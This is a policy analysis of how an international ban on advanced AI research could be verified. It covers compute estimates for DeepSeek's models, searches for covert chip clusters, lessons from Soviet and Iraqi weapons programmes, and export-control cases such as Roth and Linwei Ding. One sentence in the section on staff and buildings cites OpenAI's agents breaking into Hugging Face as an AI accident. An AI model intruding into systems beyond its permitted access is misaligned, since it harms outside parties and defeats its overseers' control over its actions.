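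The more serious accusation was that the final run itself had been larger than declared. Outsiders could check part of this, because DeepSeek had published the weights. Anyone could confirm that V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion work on each token. Epoch AI used the rule of thumb for training compute:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

To complete that many operations in the declared time, the chips would have had to run at about 23% of their peak speed for eight-bit numbers. This is within the 15% to 35% range that Epoch AI generally assumes for pretraining. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately estimates about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the declared 2.8 million. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported.

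These checks show that the declared figures are consistent with each other. They would still be consistent if DeepSeek had trained on twice as many tokens for twice as long and reported half of each. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei took the published cost at face value but noted that outsiders can verify a model's size and not the number of tokens it was trained on. Verifying the declared figures would have required records from the cluster or measurements of its chips during the run.

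The other piece of evidence is V3's performance. DeepSeek released V3 five months after Llama 3.1, and V3 used 11 times fewer chip-hours. Ordinary progress of threefold to sixteenfold a year accounts for a factor of 1.6 to 3.2 over five months, which leaves a factor of 3.5 to 7 unexplained. That is about one standard deviation and well below the 25-fold alarm threshold.

Amodei made a similar comparison with American models and found even less to explain. He assumed that training costs fall fourfold a year and that V3 was about twofold behind American models developed a year earlier. On those assumptions, a model that cost an eighth as much as they did would be on trend, and he judged that V3 was on trend at best. But he gave the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet only as a few tens of millions of dollars, so nobody else could repeat the calculation precisely. He was also arguing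 for stricter export controls against China, though his conclusion suggested that DeepSeek had been honest.

DeepSeek had better methods than Meta. Its V3 model outperformed Llama 3 70B with about half the training compute, which Epoch AI attributed to architectural innovations that the Llama model lacked and perhaps to better data. Outsiders knew about those innovations because DeepSeek had described them. If DeepSeek had kept them secret, a residual test with a fivefold standard deviation would probably not have revealed them.

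R1 is a test of how well outsiders can estimate compute that a developer has not declared. Using the details in DeepSeek's paper and guessing the rest, Epoch AI estimated that the additional training that turned V3 into R1 cost around $1 million. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that it cost $294,000, for a run on 512 H800s (Jacobs, *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*). If that figure is right, Epoch AI's estimate was more than three times the actual cost, even though DeepSeek had described the method in unusual detail.

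### Training compute that companies no longer publish

Leading closed laboratories publish far less than DeepSeek did. For large proprietary models, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* had to rely on estimates from one website, LifeArchitect.ai. The study puts GPT-4.5's training at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. In its work on OpenAI's budget, Epoch AI assumed chip counts and training times for the same model that imply between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% of peak speed, which is 7 to 32 times less. An inspector who used the wrong figure could raise a false alarm or miss a large advance.

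Other comparisons leave such models out. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) found that newer models such as R1 beat older ones trained with the same compute, but he could not include o1 because Epoch AI had no estimate of its training compute. Epoch AI also reports that compute data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. A baseline built from public data therefore uses mostly open models to predict closed ones.

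An agreement could correct this by requiring laboratories to tell inspectors, in confidence, how much compute they used to build their existing models. Inspectors could not check those figures by measurement, but laboratories would have declared many of them before knowing which later models they might want to hide. For new models, monitors on the chips could count the operations directly. A high residual would then point to methods, data or distillation, because the inspectors would already know the compute.

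### What inspectors can do with an alarm

Scher recommends capability tests mainly for agreements that let inspectors see little of how laboratories develop their models, for example because governments would not accept closer checks. Inspectors still need access to the model, so the tests cannot cover a project that keeps its model secret.

Where inspectors do have access, an alarm gives them a specific reason to ask for training code, data and computing logs. They could also ask the laboratory to train several small models with the exact recipe it declared. Results follow compute much more closely within a single recipe than across companies. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy rises predictably with training compute when the recipe is fixed. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of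 Language Models* (2025) used smaller training runs to forecast the results of a model trained with 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. The forecasts were useful if some of the smaller runs used at least about a hundredth of that compute.

For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest of the small models would therefore need at least 10²² FLOP. If results from the small models can be used to predict the large one's score, the declared recipe explains the surplus, and inspectors can check that recipe for anything forbidden. If the large model scores far higher than predicted, the declaration is probably false or incomplete. Inspectors would still need the logs or a witness to learn whether the laboratory concealed computation, training data or a new method.

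## Searching for secret research projects

Laboratory visits and model tests work only on projects that inspectors know about. A government that wants to break an agreement can put a team in an unmarked building with its own chips and never submit a model for testing. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest part of verifying research restrictions, because a violator could use them both for experiments and for running AI models that do research. Inspectors can search for a secret project's chips and, until AI systems can do the research alone, for its human experts.

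### How small a cluster inspectors can find

About half of the innovations Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s, far too few to find reliably. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the chance of finding larger clusters changes with their size. The last column of the table assumes that the chips run at 40% of their peak speed.

| Cluster | What someone outside could notice | Time to complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run |
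|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Cooling towers that are unusual for such a small building, and a constant load of 10 megawatts | 3 days |
| 1,000 H100s | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days |
| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 290 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that clusters of 10,000 H100s are still mostly detectable, mainly by satellite, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. The threshold comes from a single test, in which a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. Electricity records don't help much in finding the smallest clusters, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 H100s.

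These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If a state is trying to hide it, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Even 10,000 H100s could complete 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, more than the estimated training compute of GPT-4. A state that is good at concealment could therefore train large models in secret as well as run experiments.

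Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for hidden buildings. Few companies can make advanced chips, so this should work well for future production, but chips already sold are harder to track. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the data centres of only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Even a far better count would miss small clusters, since 100 chips are only 0.0005% of the total.

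### How many people to watch

If Scher is right that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant, an intelligence agency could keep a list of them and check what they publish and where they work, but could follow only a few closely. A list that also covered all software engineers and everyone at AI chip companies would include tens of millions of people.

A ban would leave fewer people doing the research. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but he calls this speculative, and it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced. If 30,000 people did the research before the ban, the remaining effort would equal that of 300 to 3,000 people. They might achieve little as academics working alone, but they might achieve much more in a single project, since OpenAI named only 287 contributors to GPT-4.

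The guess is also a poor guide to what a government could do in secret, because it depends on the law deterring researchers and investors. A state that runs a covert project can promise its researchers that they won't be prosecuted, and it doesn't need investors.

### Ways of searching

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are probably the most effective ways to find a covert project. He would model rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial misconduct 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would add anonymity and asylum, including for the whistleblower's family. A secret government project would not yield a fine to share, so the parties would have to set aside the reward money in advance.

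Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward because states would sign such a strict treaty only if many people feared advanced AI. They also point out that a data centre needs electricians, cooling technicians and hardware suppliers, as well as researchers. This is a reasonable argument, but a government running a secret project would try to recruit people who don't share that fear, and a technician may not know what the chips are for.

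States can also spy on each other. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 allowed each side to monitor the other with satellites and similar means, and forbade interference with that monitoring. For AI, Scher suggests intercepting communications, tracing payments for chips and staff, and running sting operations in which agents pose as recruiters or as customers for hidden chips. An international inspectorate would depend heavily on intelligence from states. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

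Inspectors with a list of researchers could also interview people whose recent work nobody can account for. Scher would let them use lie detectors as an extra screen, though scientists have not established that these are reliable. If a particular building came under suspicion, inspectors would need to search it at short notice. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve the warrant so that local officials could not block the search or warn the suspects.

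Analysing publications, as the IAEA does, would miss a covert project that publishes nothing, although in one famous case a reader learned something from the absence of publications.

### Flerov and the missing papers

Georgy Flerov was a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium atoms can split without outside neutrons. During the war he served with an air force reconnaissance squadron and kept looking for new research on uranium. *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, an encyclopaedia biography, recounts that he noticed foreign journals had stopped publishing articles on the subject. He concluded that other countries had made the work secret because they were building a bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to scientists and officials, and finally to Stalin.

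Flerov was right, but it is unclear how much his letters achieved. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that Stalin may never have seen the one addressed to him. Stalin did start a small programme to build an atomic bomb in late 1942 or early 1943, but by then he also had spies' reports on British and American work. Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, later complained to the head of the secret police that the situation was still "completely unsatisfactory".

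Flerov's method would work badly under a research ban. He could infer a secret project from missing papers because physicists had published freely until then. Leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, and under a ban everyone is supposed to stop publishing, so a lack of papers would look like compliance. Tracking specialists might reveal more. If 50 specialists in training large models left their jobs within a few months and none took a visible new one, an intelligence agency would have good reason to find out where they had gone.

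### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and production of biological weapons but has no inspectors. Around 1974 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. The government used it to develop biological weapons, and it employed about 30,000 people at its peak.

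An early warning about the wider Soviet programme came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued for years about whether to believe it. The decisive evidence on Biopreparat came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad and defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts still denied everything. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States that year and described the programme in detail.

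Biopreparat's record suggests that a large staff may not be enough to make a secret leak. If Biopreparat employed an average of 15,000 people over the 15 years before Pasechnik defected, it had one such defector in 225,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a project with 300 staff would have a 0.4% chance of exposure in three years.

The rate should be much higher for AI researchers in most countries. Soviet citizens could seldom travel, and many of Biopreparat's employees did not know what their work was for. A researcher who writes code to train a large model almost certainly knows its purpose. But even if each person were 100 times as likely to talk, the project's chance of exposure within three years would be only about one in three.

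### Iraq before 1991 and before 2003

Iraq belonged to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared. They did not discover that it was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at a research centre they visited. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American list of bombing targets contained two nuclear sites, but UN inspectors later found more than 20.

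The inspectors succeeded because Iraq lost the war and had to accept searches almost anywhere. In June 1991, after a tip from a defector, they photographed trucks carrying away large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. The United States had used this method in the 1940s and then abandoned it, so Western analysts had not expected Iraq to try it. Intelligence agencies looking for AI projects could make a similar mistake if they searched only for large clusters and the violator had found a method that needed few chips.

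Purchase records helped to expose Iraq's biological weapons. Inspectors learned from suppliers that Iraq had bought tens of tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan. He had run the weapons programmes, and after his defection Iraq handed over a large store of documents.

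Kamel also told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. This was largely true, but Iraq had destroyed many of them secretly in 1991 and could not prove it. After inspectors left in 1998, intelligence agencies could learn much less about the country. In October 2002 an official American assessment concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. One important source, an Iraqi in Germany with the code name Curveball, had made up his account of mobile germ laboratories. After the invasion of March 2003, American investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

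Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway. Later inquiries found that analysts, influenced by their failure to detect the extent of Iraq's programme before 1991, had treated missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. Governments could make the same mistake under an AI agreement. With a million chips unaccounted for, a suspicious government could always argue that its rival might be hiding some. An honest rival could not prove otherwise, especially if it had scrapped old chips without keeping records.

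### Staff, time and buildings in an AI project

A covert AI project could be much smaller than the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, which employed thousands of people. A few dozen people could run useful AI experiments, and a few hundred could build a large model. Baker and colleagues think that even if AI takes over the engineering, some people could remain to manage the work and maintain the data centres.

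A secret AI project could also finish sooner than these weapons programs did. Biopreparat had been working for about 15 years when Pasechnik defected, and Iraq's enrichment effort had been running for nearly a decade when inspectors found it, so whistleblowers and spies had years to expose them. An AI project that started from published methods and open models might need only months.

Buildings are the weakest clue to a secret AI project. Uranium enrichment plants and biological weapons factories contain special equipment, and inspectors can find traces of uranium or anthrax long after production stops. But a hidden AI cluster uses the same servers as a legal one, and its operators can erase the files or carry them away on a disk.

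Of the features that exposed past weapons programs, purchasing carries over best to AI. A violator needs chips that only a few factories can make, so suppliers' records could expose it, as they exposed Iraq, unless it bought the chips before tracking began. Accidents could also expose a covert project, as an anthrax leak did in Sverdlovsk. An AI accident can harm outsiders who have strong reason to investigate, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

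### Why nobody has used challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a strong tool for finding secret sites, the "challenge" inspection. Since 1997, any member has been able to demand one at short notice anywhere in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The treaty organisation's Executive Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters majority (Trapp 2019, *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*), which means 31 of its 41 members would have to vote against it.

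No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention in the treaty's first years but did not request one. The more telling case is Syria, which joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus. By 2014 there were reports of new attacks and doubts about whether Syria had declared everything. The Council had approved a stronger rule for Syria, under which inspectors would visit any site that a member named unless the organisation's director-general thought the visit unwarranted, but no member used it. No state demanded a challenge inspection after the April 2018 attack on Douma either, which killed about 43 people according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020).

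Trapp suggests that governments feared the political risks and the damage a failed inspection would do to the procedure. An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and seems to clear the accused. The Council was also used to deciding by consensus and tended to put off disputes. The director-general instead set up two investigative teams with Syria's agreement. This got inspectors into the country, but the teams' mandates depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support.

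The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to use the procedure to set a precedent. The procedure had by then gone unused for 24 years, so any request would look like an extraordinary accusation.

The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024 gave inspectors much better access. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that Syria had declared 26 sites and that more than 100 others may have been involved in its chemical weapons program. In May 2026 inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical munitions that Assad had hidden, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. Nobody can know whether a challenge inspection would have found them earlier.

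Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into a suspected site. Chemical inspectors might still find residues after that delay. An AI team could erase its files and remove a hundred chips well within that time, so an AI agreement would need much faster access.

An AI agreement could also make such visits routine by letting each party inspect a fixed number of places of its choice each year, declared or not. New START allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 short-notice inspections a year each, though only at declared bases. They carried out 328 before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020, and requesting an inspection did not imply an accusation. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that use at least as much power as 100 H100s. Twenty random visits a year would cover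 at most 0.2% of them, so the parties would still need spies or whistleblowers to tell them where to look.

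## Licensing the transfer of technical knowledge

A secret project needs to do less research of its own if someone at a leading laboratory passes on the methods. Export control laws already require companies to get a licence before sending certain sensitive goods abroad. They also cover intangible technology transfer, in which controlled knowledge passes to a foreigner by speech, email, download, teaching or hiring. An agreement on AI research could build on these laws, but they do not currently cover most training methods, and the authorities have almost never caught a transfer of knowledge as it happened.

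### From controlled goods to controlled knowledge

Most Western control lists derive from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states. Since 1996 its members have agreed on which weapons and dual-use items (civilian products with military uses) to control, and each member writes the list into its own law. China is not a member, but Russia is, and it can block changes because the group decides by consensus.

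The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies* (2022) covers "technology" as well as goods and software. Technology is the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, whether given in documents or through training and advice. Under a general note in the list, members control this information if it is "required" for a listed item. "Required" has a narrow meaning, so if the list includes chips above a certain speed, members control information about the design step that achieves that speed, but not a general textbook on chip design.

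The Wassenaar Arrangement controls technical knowledge that is "required" for a product on its control list. The list has no entry for general-purpose language models, so a recipe for training one is not "required" for anything on it.

The note also exempts information in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. Global Affairs Canada uses the same wording in its guide to the country's controls. Information is in the public domain if people may pass it on freely, even if it would help a rival. This exemption covers most AI papers, including the one in which DeepSeek explained how it trained R1. The exemption for basic research is narrower because it applies only to work without a specific practical aim. In 2012 the Dutch government made a virologist apply for an export licence before he published research on influenza.

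### Deemed exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The home country is the one where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Technology can be released in conversation, or by letting someone see a document or machine that reveals it. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* lists universities, research institutions and computer companies among the typical users of licences for such releases.

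The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States, so a company may tell a Chinese engineer with a green card anything it may tell an American.

American law also exempts published information and "fundamental research", a broader category than basic research in the Wassenaar list. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) defines it as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A company's secret research does not qualify, but university work usually does, and Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* tells staff that most of their research needs no licence.

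Under these rules, a laboratory may need a licence to show a controlled document to one foreign colleague, but it can generally publish the same document without a licence if the document is unclassified and the laboratory owns it.

### An engineer and an unpublished recipe

Suppose that an American laboratory employs a Chinese engineer on a work visa. A colleague shows her an unpublished recipe for training a large language model, which sets out the mixture of training texts, the optimizer settings and the stages of reinforcement learning. The laboratory's export lawyer would work through the rules in this order:

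1. The colleague has released information, because the engineer read it.
2. She is a foreign person under the rules, because she has no green card.
3. The recipe falls under the export regulations, because the laboratory has neither published it nor produced it in research that it intends to publish.
4. The recipe is not on the control list, because it is not required for a listed product.

The fourth answer means the engineer can legally read the recipe, because unlisted information belongs to EAR99, a residual category that needs a licence only for certain embargoed countries, blacklisted recipients and forbidden uses. The laboratory should have reached the same answer before it hired her. The New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* explains to the consortium's staff that employers must certify on certain visa petitions whether the applicant will need an export licence.

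Small changes to the example can change the result.

| Change | Does the laboratory need a licence? |
|---|---|
| The engineer has a green card | No, whatever the document contains |
| The laboratory has posted the recipe on a public website | No |
| The document also explains how to make a listed product | Possibly, depending on the product and her nationality |
| The laboratory knows that the recipe will go to a Chinese missile programme | Yes, under separate rules on forbidden uses |

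A government could add an entry to its export control list for methods of training models above a certain size. Many researchers in American AI laboratories are foreign citizens, so the laboratories would have to apply for hundreds or thousands of licences, or keep some staff away from the most important documents. The entry would also have to define which methods it covers, a problem that MIRI's draft treaty has not solved either.

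### European and British rules

The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation controls technology mainly when it leaves the Union. An exporter needs a licence to email controlled technology to someone outside the Union, to put it on a server where that person can open it, or to read it out to them over the telephone. If the engineer in the example were in Paris, her colleague could generally show her the recipe without exporting anything. The regulation also covers technical assistance to visitors from outside the Union, but only when it concerns weapons of mass destruction or military uses in countries under an arms embargo.

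Britain kept the EU's export control list when it left the EU. The retained text of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2199* (2019) contains the same kind of technology notes, and the UK government's *UK export control list* (2025) marks the entries that come from Wassenaar. Britain has no general deemed-export rule, but it vets students and researchers from many countries before they may work in certain sensitive fields, so the check comes at the start of a person's stay instead of at each conversation.

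### The rule on model weights

The United States tried once to control AI models themselves. On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule sorted countries into groups for chip exports and put the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on the control list. It exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one. Companies from the United States and about 18 close allies could avoid most of the licensing.

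The rule did not cover training methods, probably because they are harder to control than weights. Weights are a large file that a company can secure, and the number of training operations gives a clear threshold. Methods have no comparable number, and many of the important ones were already public.

But like any fixed compute threshold, this one would have weakened as methods improved, even if nobody stole any weights. Developers of open models could also have narrowed the rule by releasing stronger models, each of which would have exempted the closed models weaker than it.

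The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It called the rule too bureaucratic and promised a replacement. On the same day, BIS warned companies that they might need a licence to help train a model if they knew it was meant for weapons of mass destruction or Chinese military intelligence. By late 2026, no comparable licensing rule for weights or training methods appears to have followed. The department has mainly changed its controls on hardware, such as by permitting the sale of H200 chips to China and through the November 2026 rules on remote access to chips.

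### Licences and penalties

When the deemed-export rule requires a licence, the government usually grants it. Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that the Commerce Department had approved 822 deemed-export applications in the previous fiscal year and rejected three. Nearly three-quarters of the approvals concerned Chinese nationals. The licences came with conditions, such as limits on what the employee could see, but officials seldom visited companies to check compliance. The figures are old, but they show that a licensing office can learn who is going to see which technology but depends on the employer for everything after that.

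Companies that break the rule mostly face modest fines. In 2014 Intevac, a Californian equipment maker, agreed to pay $115,000 for letting a Russian engineer on its staff see controlled technology without a licence, and for continuing to do so while its licence application was pending. The government knew about the case because Intevac had reported itself.

### The Roth case

People have gone to prison for sharing knowledge. The best-known case is John Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee. He worked on a US Air Force project to control the flight of small drones with plasma, an electrically charged gas. Because the work was military, it fell under the Arms Export Control Act, which has a stricter control list than the one for dual-use goods.

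According to the Sixth Circuit's appeal judgment, *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011), Roth had signed a contract acknowledging the export controls. He nevertheless let a Chinese graduate student, Xin Dai, see project reports, and he wanted an Iranian student to take over from Dai. The university's export control officer, Robin Witherspoon, told him the data were controlled. She also warned him not to take anything from the project on a lecture trip to China in May 2006.

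Roth took a printed weekly report, a flash drive with more reports and a laptop that held a confidential weapons proposal. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip. But while he was there, Roth had Dai email a paper containing project data to him through a Chinese professor's account.

A jury convicted him in September 2008 of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of exporting defence articles and services without a licence. Courthouse News said the conviction was reportedly the first of its kind. In 2009 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

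The appeal court upheld the verdict. It held that the controls apply to every stage of a project whose final aim is a listed weapon, rejecting Roth's argument that his data were not military because the team planned to test the device on a civilian aircraft first. It also held that Roth only had to know that his conduct was unlawful, even if he did not know the data were on the list.

Both points help the prosecution when a project has a declared military purpose, as Roth's did. They would help much less with a general training method, whose inventor may have no particular product in mind. Roth's intent was also unusually easy to prove, because he had signed a contract, ignored written advice and carried the data through an airport. If he had memorised the results and discussed them over dinner in China, the charges about his trip would have been much harder to prove.

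### Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

In the main criminal case about AI know-how, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding with stealing trade secrets and later added economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the data centres where it trains AI models. The case did not involve an export licence. Ding had been a permanent resident since 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, so the deemed-export rule did not restrict what Google could show him.

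Between May 2022 and spring 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they included details of Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. This know-how about large training runs matters to anyone who wants to build a frontier model, but it does not explain how to make the model itself.

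Google's software for spotting data leaks failed to stop him. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* alleges that he pasted the material into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those. It also alleges that he let a colleague scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China.

Ding had founded a company in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and presented it to investors in Beijing in November 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) reports that Google learned of the presentation three days after he resigned in December, and only then searched its network records and found the uploads, about 19 months after the first one.

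In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August because the evidence did not show that Ding had known or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at the trial suggested Ding's Chinese colleagues were affiliated with the government. Ding applied to a government talent programme in late 2023, but only months after he had copied the files.

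On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the trade-secret thefts. The standard range was zero to six months, but the judge thought it did not reflect how serious the thefts were, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding also has to pay Google about $189,000. Sentences for trade-secret theft can be much longer when the technology is military. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who stole designs for sensors that detect missile launches, received 46 months, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*.

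Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it under a 2023 law against trade-secret theft. According to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said that the country's AI progress had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026) reports that MiraclePlus denied ever investing in Zhisuan.

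### Encryption and the right to publish code

Roth and Ding shared or took information that its owners wanted to keep secret. Governments find it much harder to control code that its author wants to publish. The United States learned this in the 1990s when it tried to restrict strong encryption software, which was then on the same export control list as tanks and missiles.

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program he had written that let ordinary people encrypt their email. It soon spread abroad over the internet, and federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years for exporting a munition without a licence. They dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges or giving a reason, so no court decided whether putting a program on the internet counts as exporting it.

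Meanwhile, Zimmermann had shown how odd the rules were by publishing the program's entire source code as a book with MIT Press in 1995. The government did not treat printed books as munitions, so anyone abroad could buy the book, scan the pages and rebuild the program. A year earlier, officials had likewise let people export another book on cryptography freely but required a licence for a diskette containing the code printed in it.

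Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote a short program called Snuffle, which turned a hash function (a formula that produces a kind of fingerprint of a text) into an encryption system. The State Department told him that Snuffle needed a licence, although hash functions did not, and he sued in 1995.

A district judge ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in May 1999 a Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas. It held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for deciding applications, and rejected applicants could not go to court.

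This ruling has little force as precedent because the court withdrew it that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000 the government relaxed its rules to let people publish encryption source code online if they notified the authorities. The larger panel never ruled, and a district judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003. Another appeals court held in April 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

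An AI licensing law would therefore raise several open questions. The Ninth Circuit panel objected to the lack of deadlines and court review, both of which Congress could add. The panel also limited its decision to source code, which people can read, and did not rule on the machine code that computers run. A training recipe written in English or a programming language is close to what Bernstein wrote, but model weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads, so a judge might well treat them differently.

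Bernstein also wanted to publish, whereas a company that hides its methods does not. A law that only restricted what laboratories may show their foreign staff would probably face a weaker legal challenge than a law against publishing, but it would not stop academics and open-source developers from putting their methods online.

### China's controls on technology and people

China controls the export of technical knowledge through several laws. Companies need a licence to transfer any technology in an official catalogue of restricted exports, including when they sell a business or license a patent. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the Chinese government added to the catalogue systems that recommend content based on users' data. This gave it a say over whether the buyer could have TikTok's recommendation algorithm. The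 Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, also applies when Chinese citizens or companies provide controlled items to foreigners, which resembles the American rule on deemed exports.

Beijing has also ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents that started in China and moved to Singapore before the sale. The Chinese government had barred two of the founders from leaving China while it investigated, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*.

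The most unusual measure restricts travel. China has long required nuclear scientists and managers of state companies to ask permission before going abroad. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that the government had extended this rule to leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Officials choose people by their importance to the country, not only by rank or employer. By September some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and the ministry responsible did not comment.

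The government has published a separate set of rules, which took effect on 15 September. According to the state newspaper China Daily, quoted in *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), they allow exit bans on people suspected of breaking export control or technology trade rules in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security.

Travel controls are easier to enforce than a licence for knowledge, because a border guard can check a passport but not what someone remembers. They also make tacit knowledge harder to transfer, since a team abroad can acquire it most easily by hiring someone who has it. But an engineer who stays in Beijing can still explain a method on a video call, and several of the companies concerned publish their models and many of their methods anyway. The controls could also prompt ambitious engineers to leave before they become important enough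 for the list.

Exit controls would also make it harder to detect covert projects under an agreement between China and the United States. Scher's plans for detecting such projects rely on whistleblowers who can claim asylum abroad with their families. A government can easily prevent this if the family needs its approval to travel abroad, even on holiday.

### How transfers come to light

The authorities did not detect the transfer of knowledge itself in any of these cases. Google found Ding's uploads after it heard about his talk, Intevac reported itself, and prosecutors could convict Roth because of his papers, his devices and the colleagues who had warned him. A conversation leaves much less evidence, and a researcher who takes a good idea to a new employer usually leaves none. The public record contains only cases that somebody discovered, so it cannot show how many transfers went unnoticed.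 Still, investigators would have more cases to show if they could detect transfers directly.

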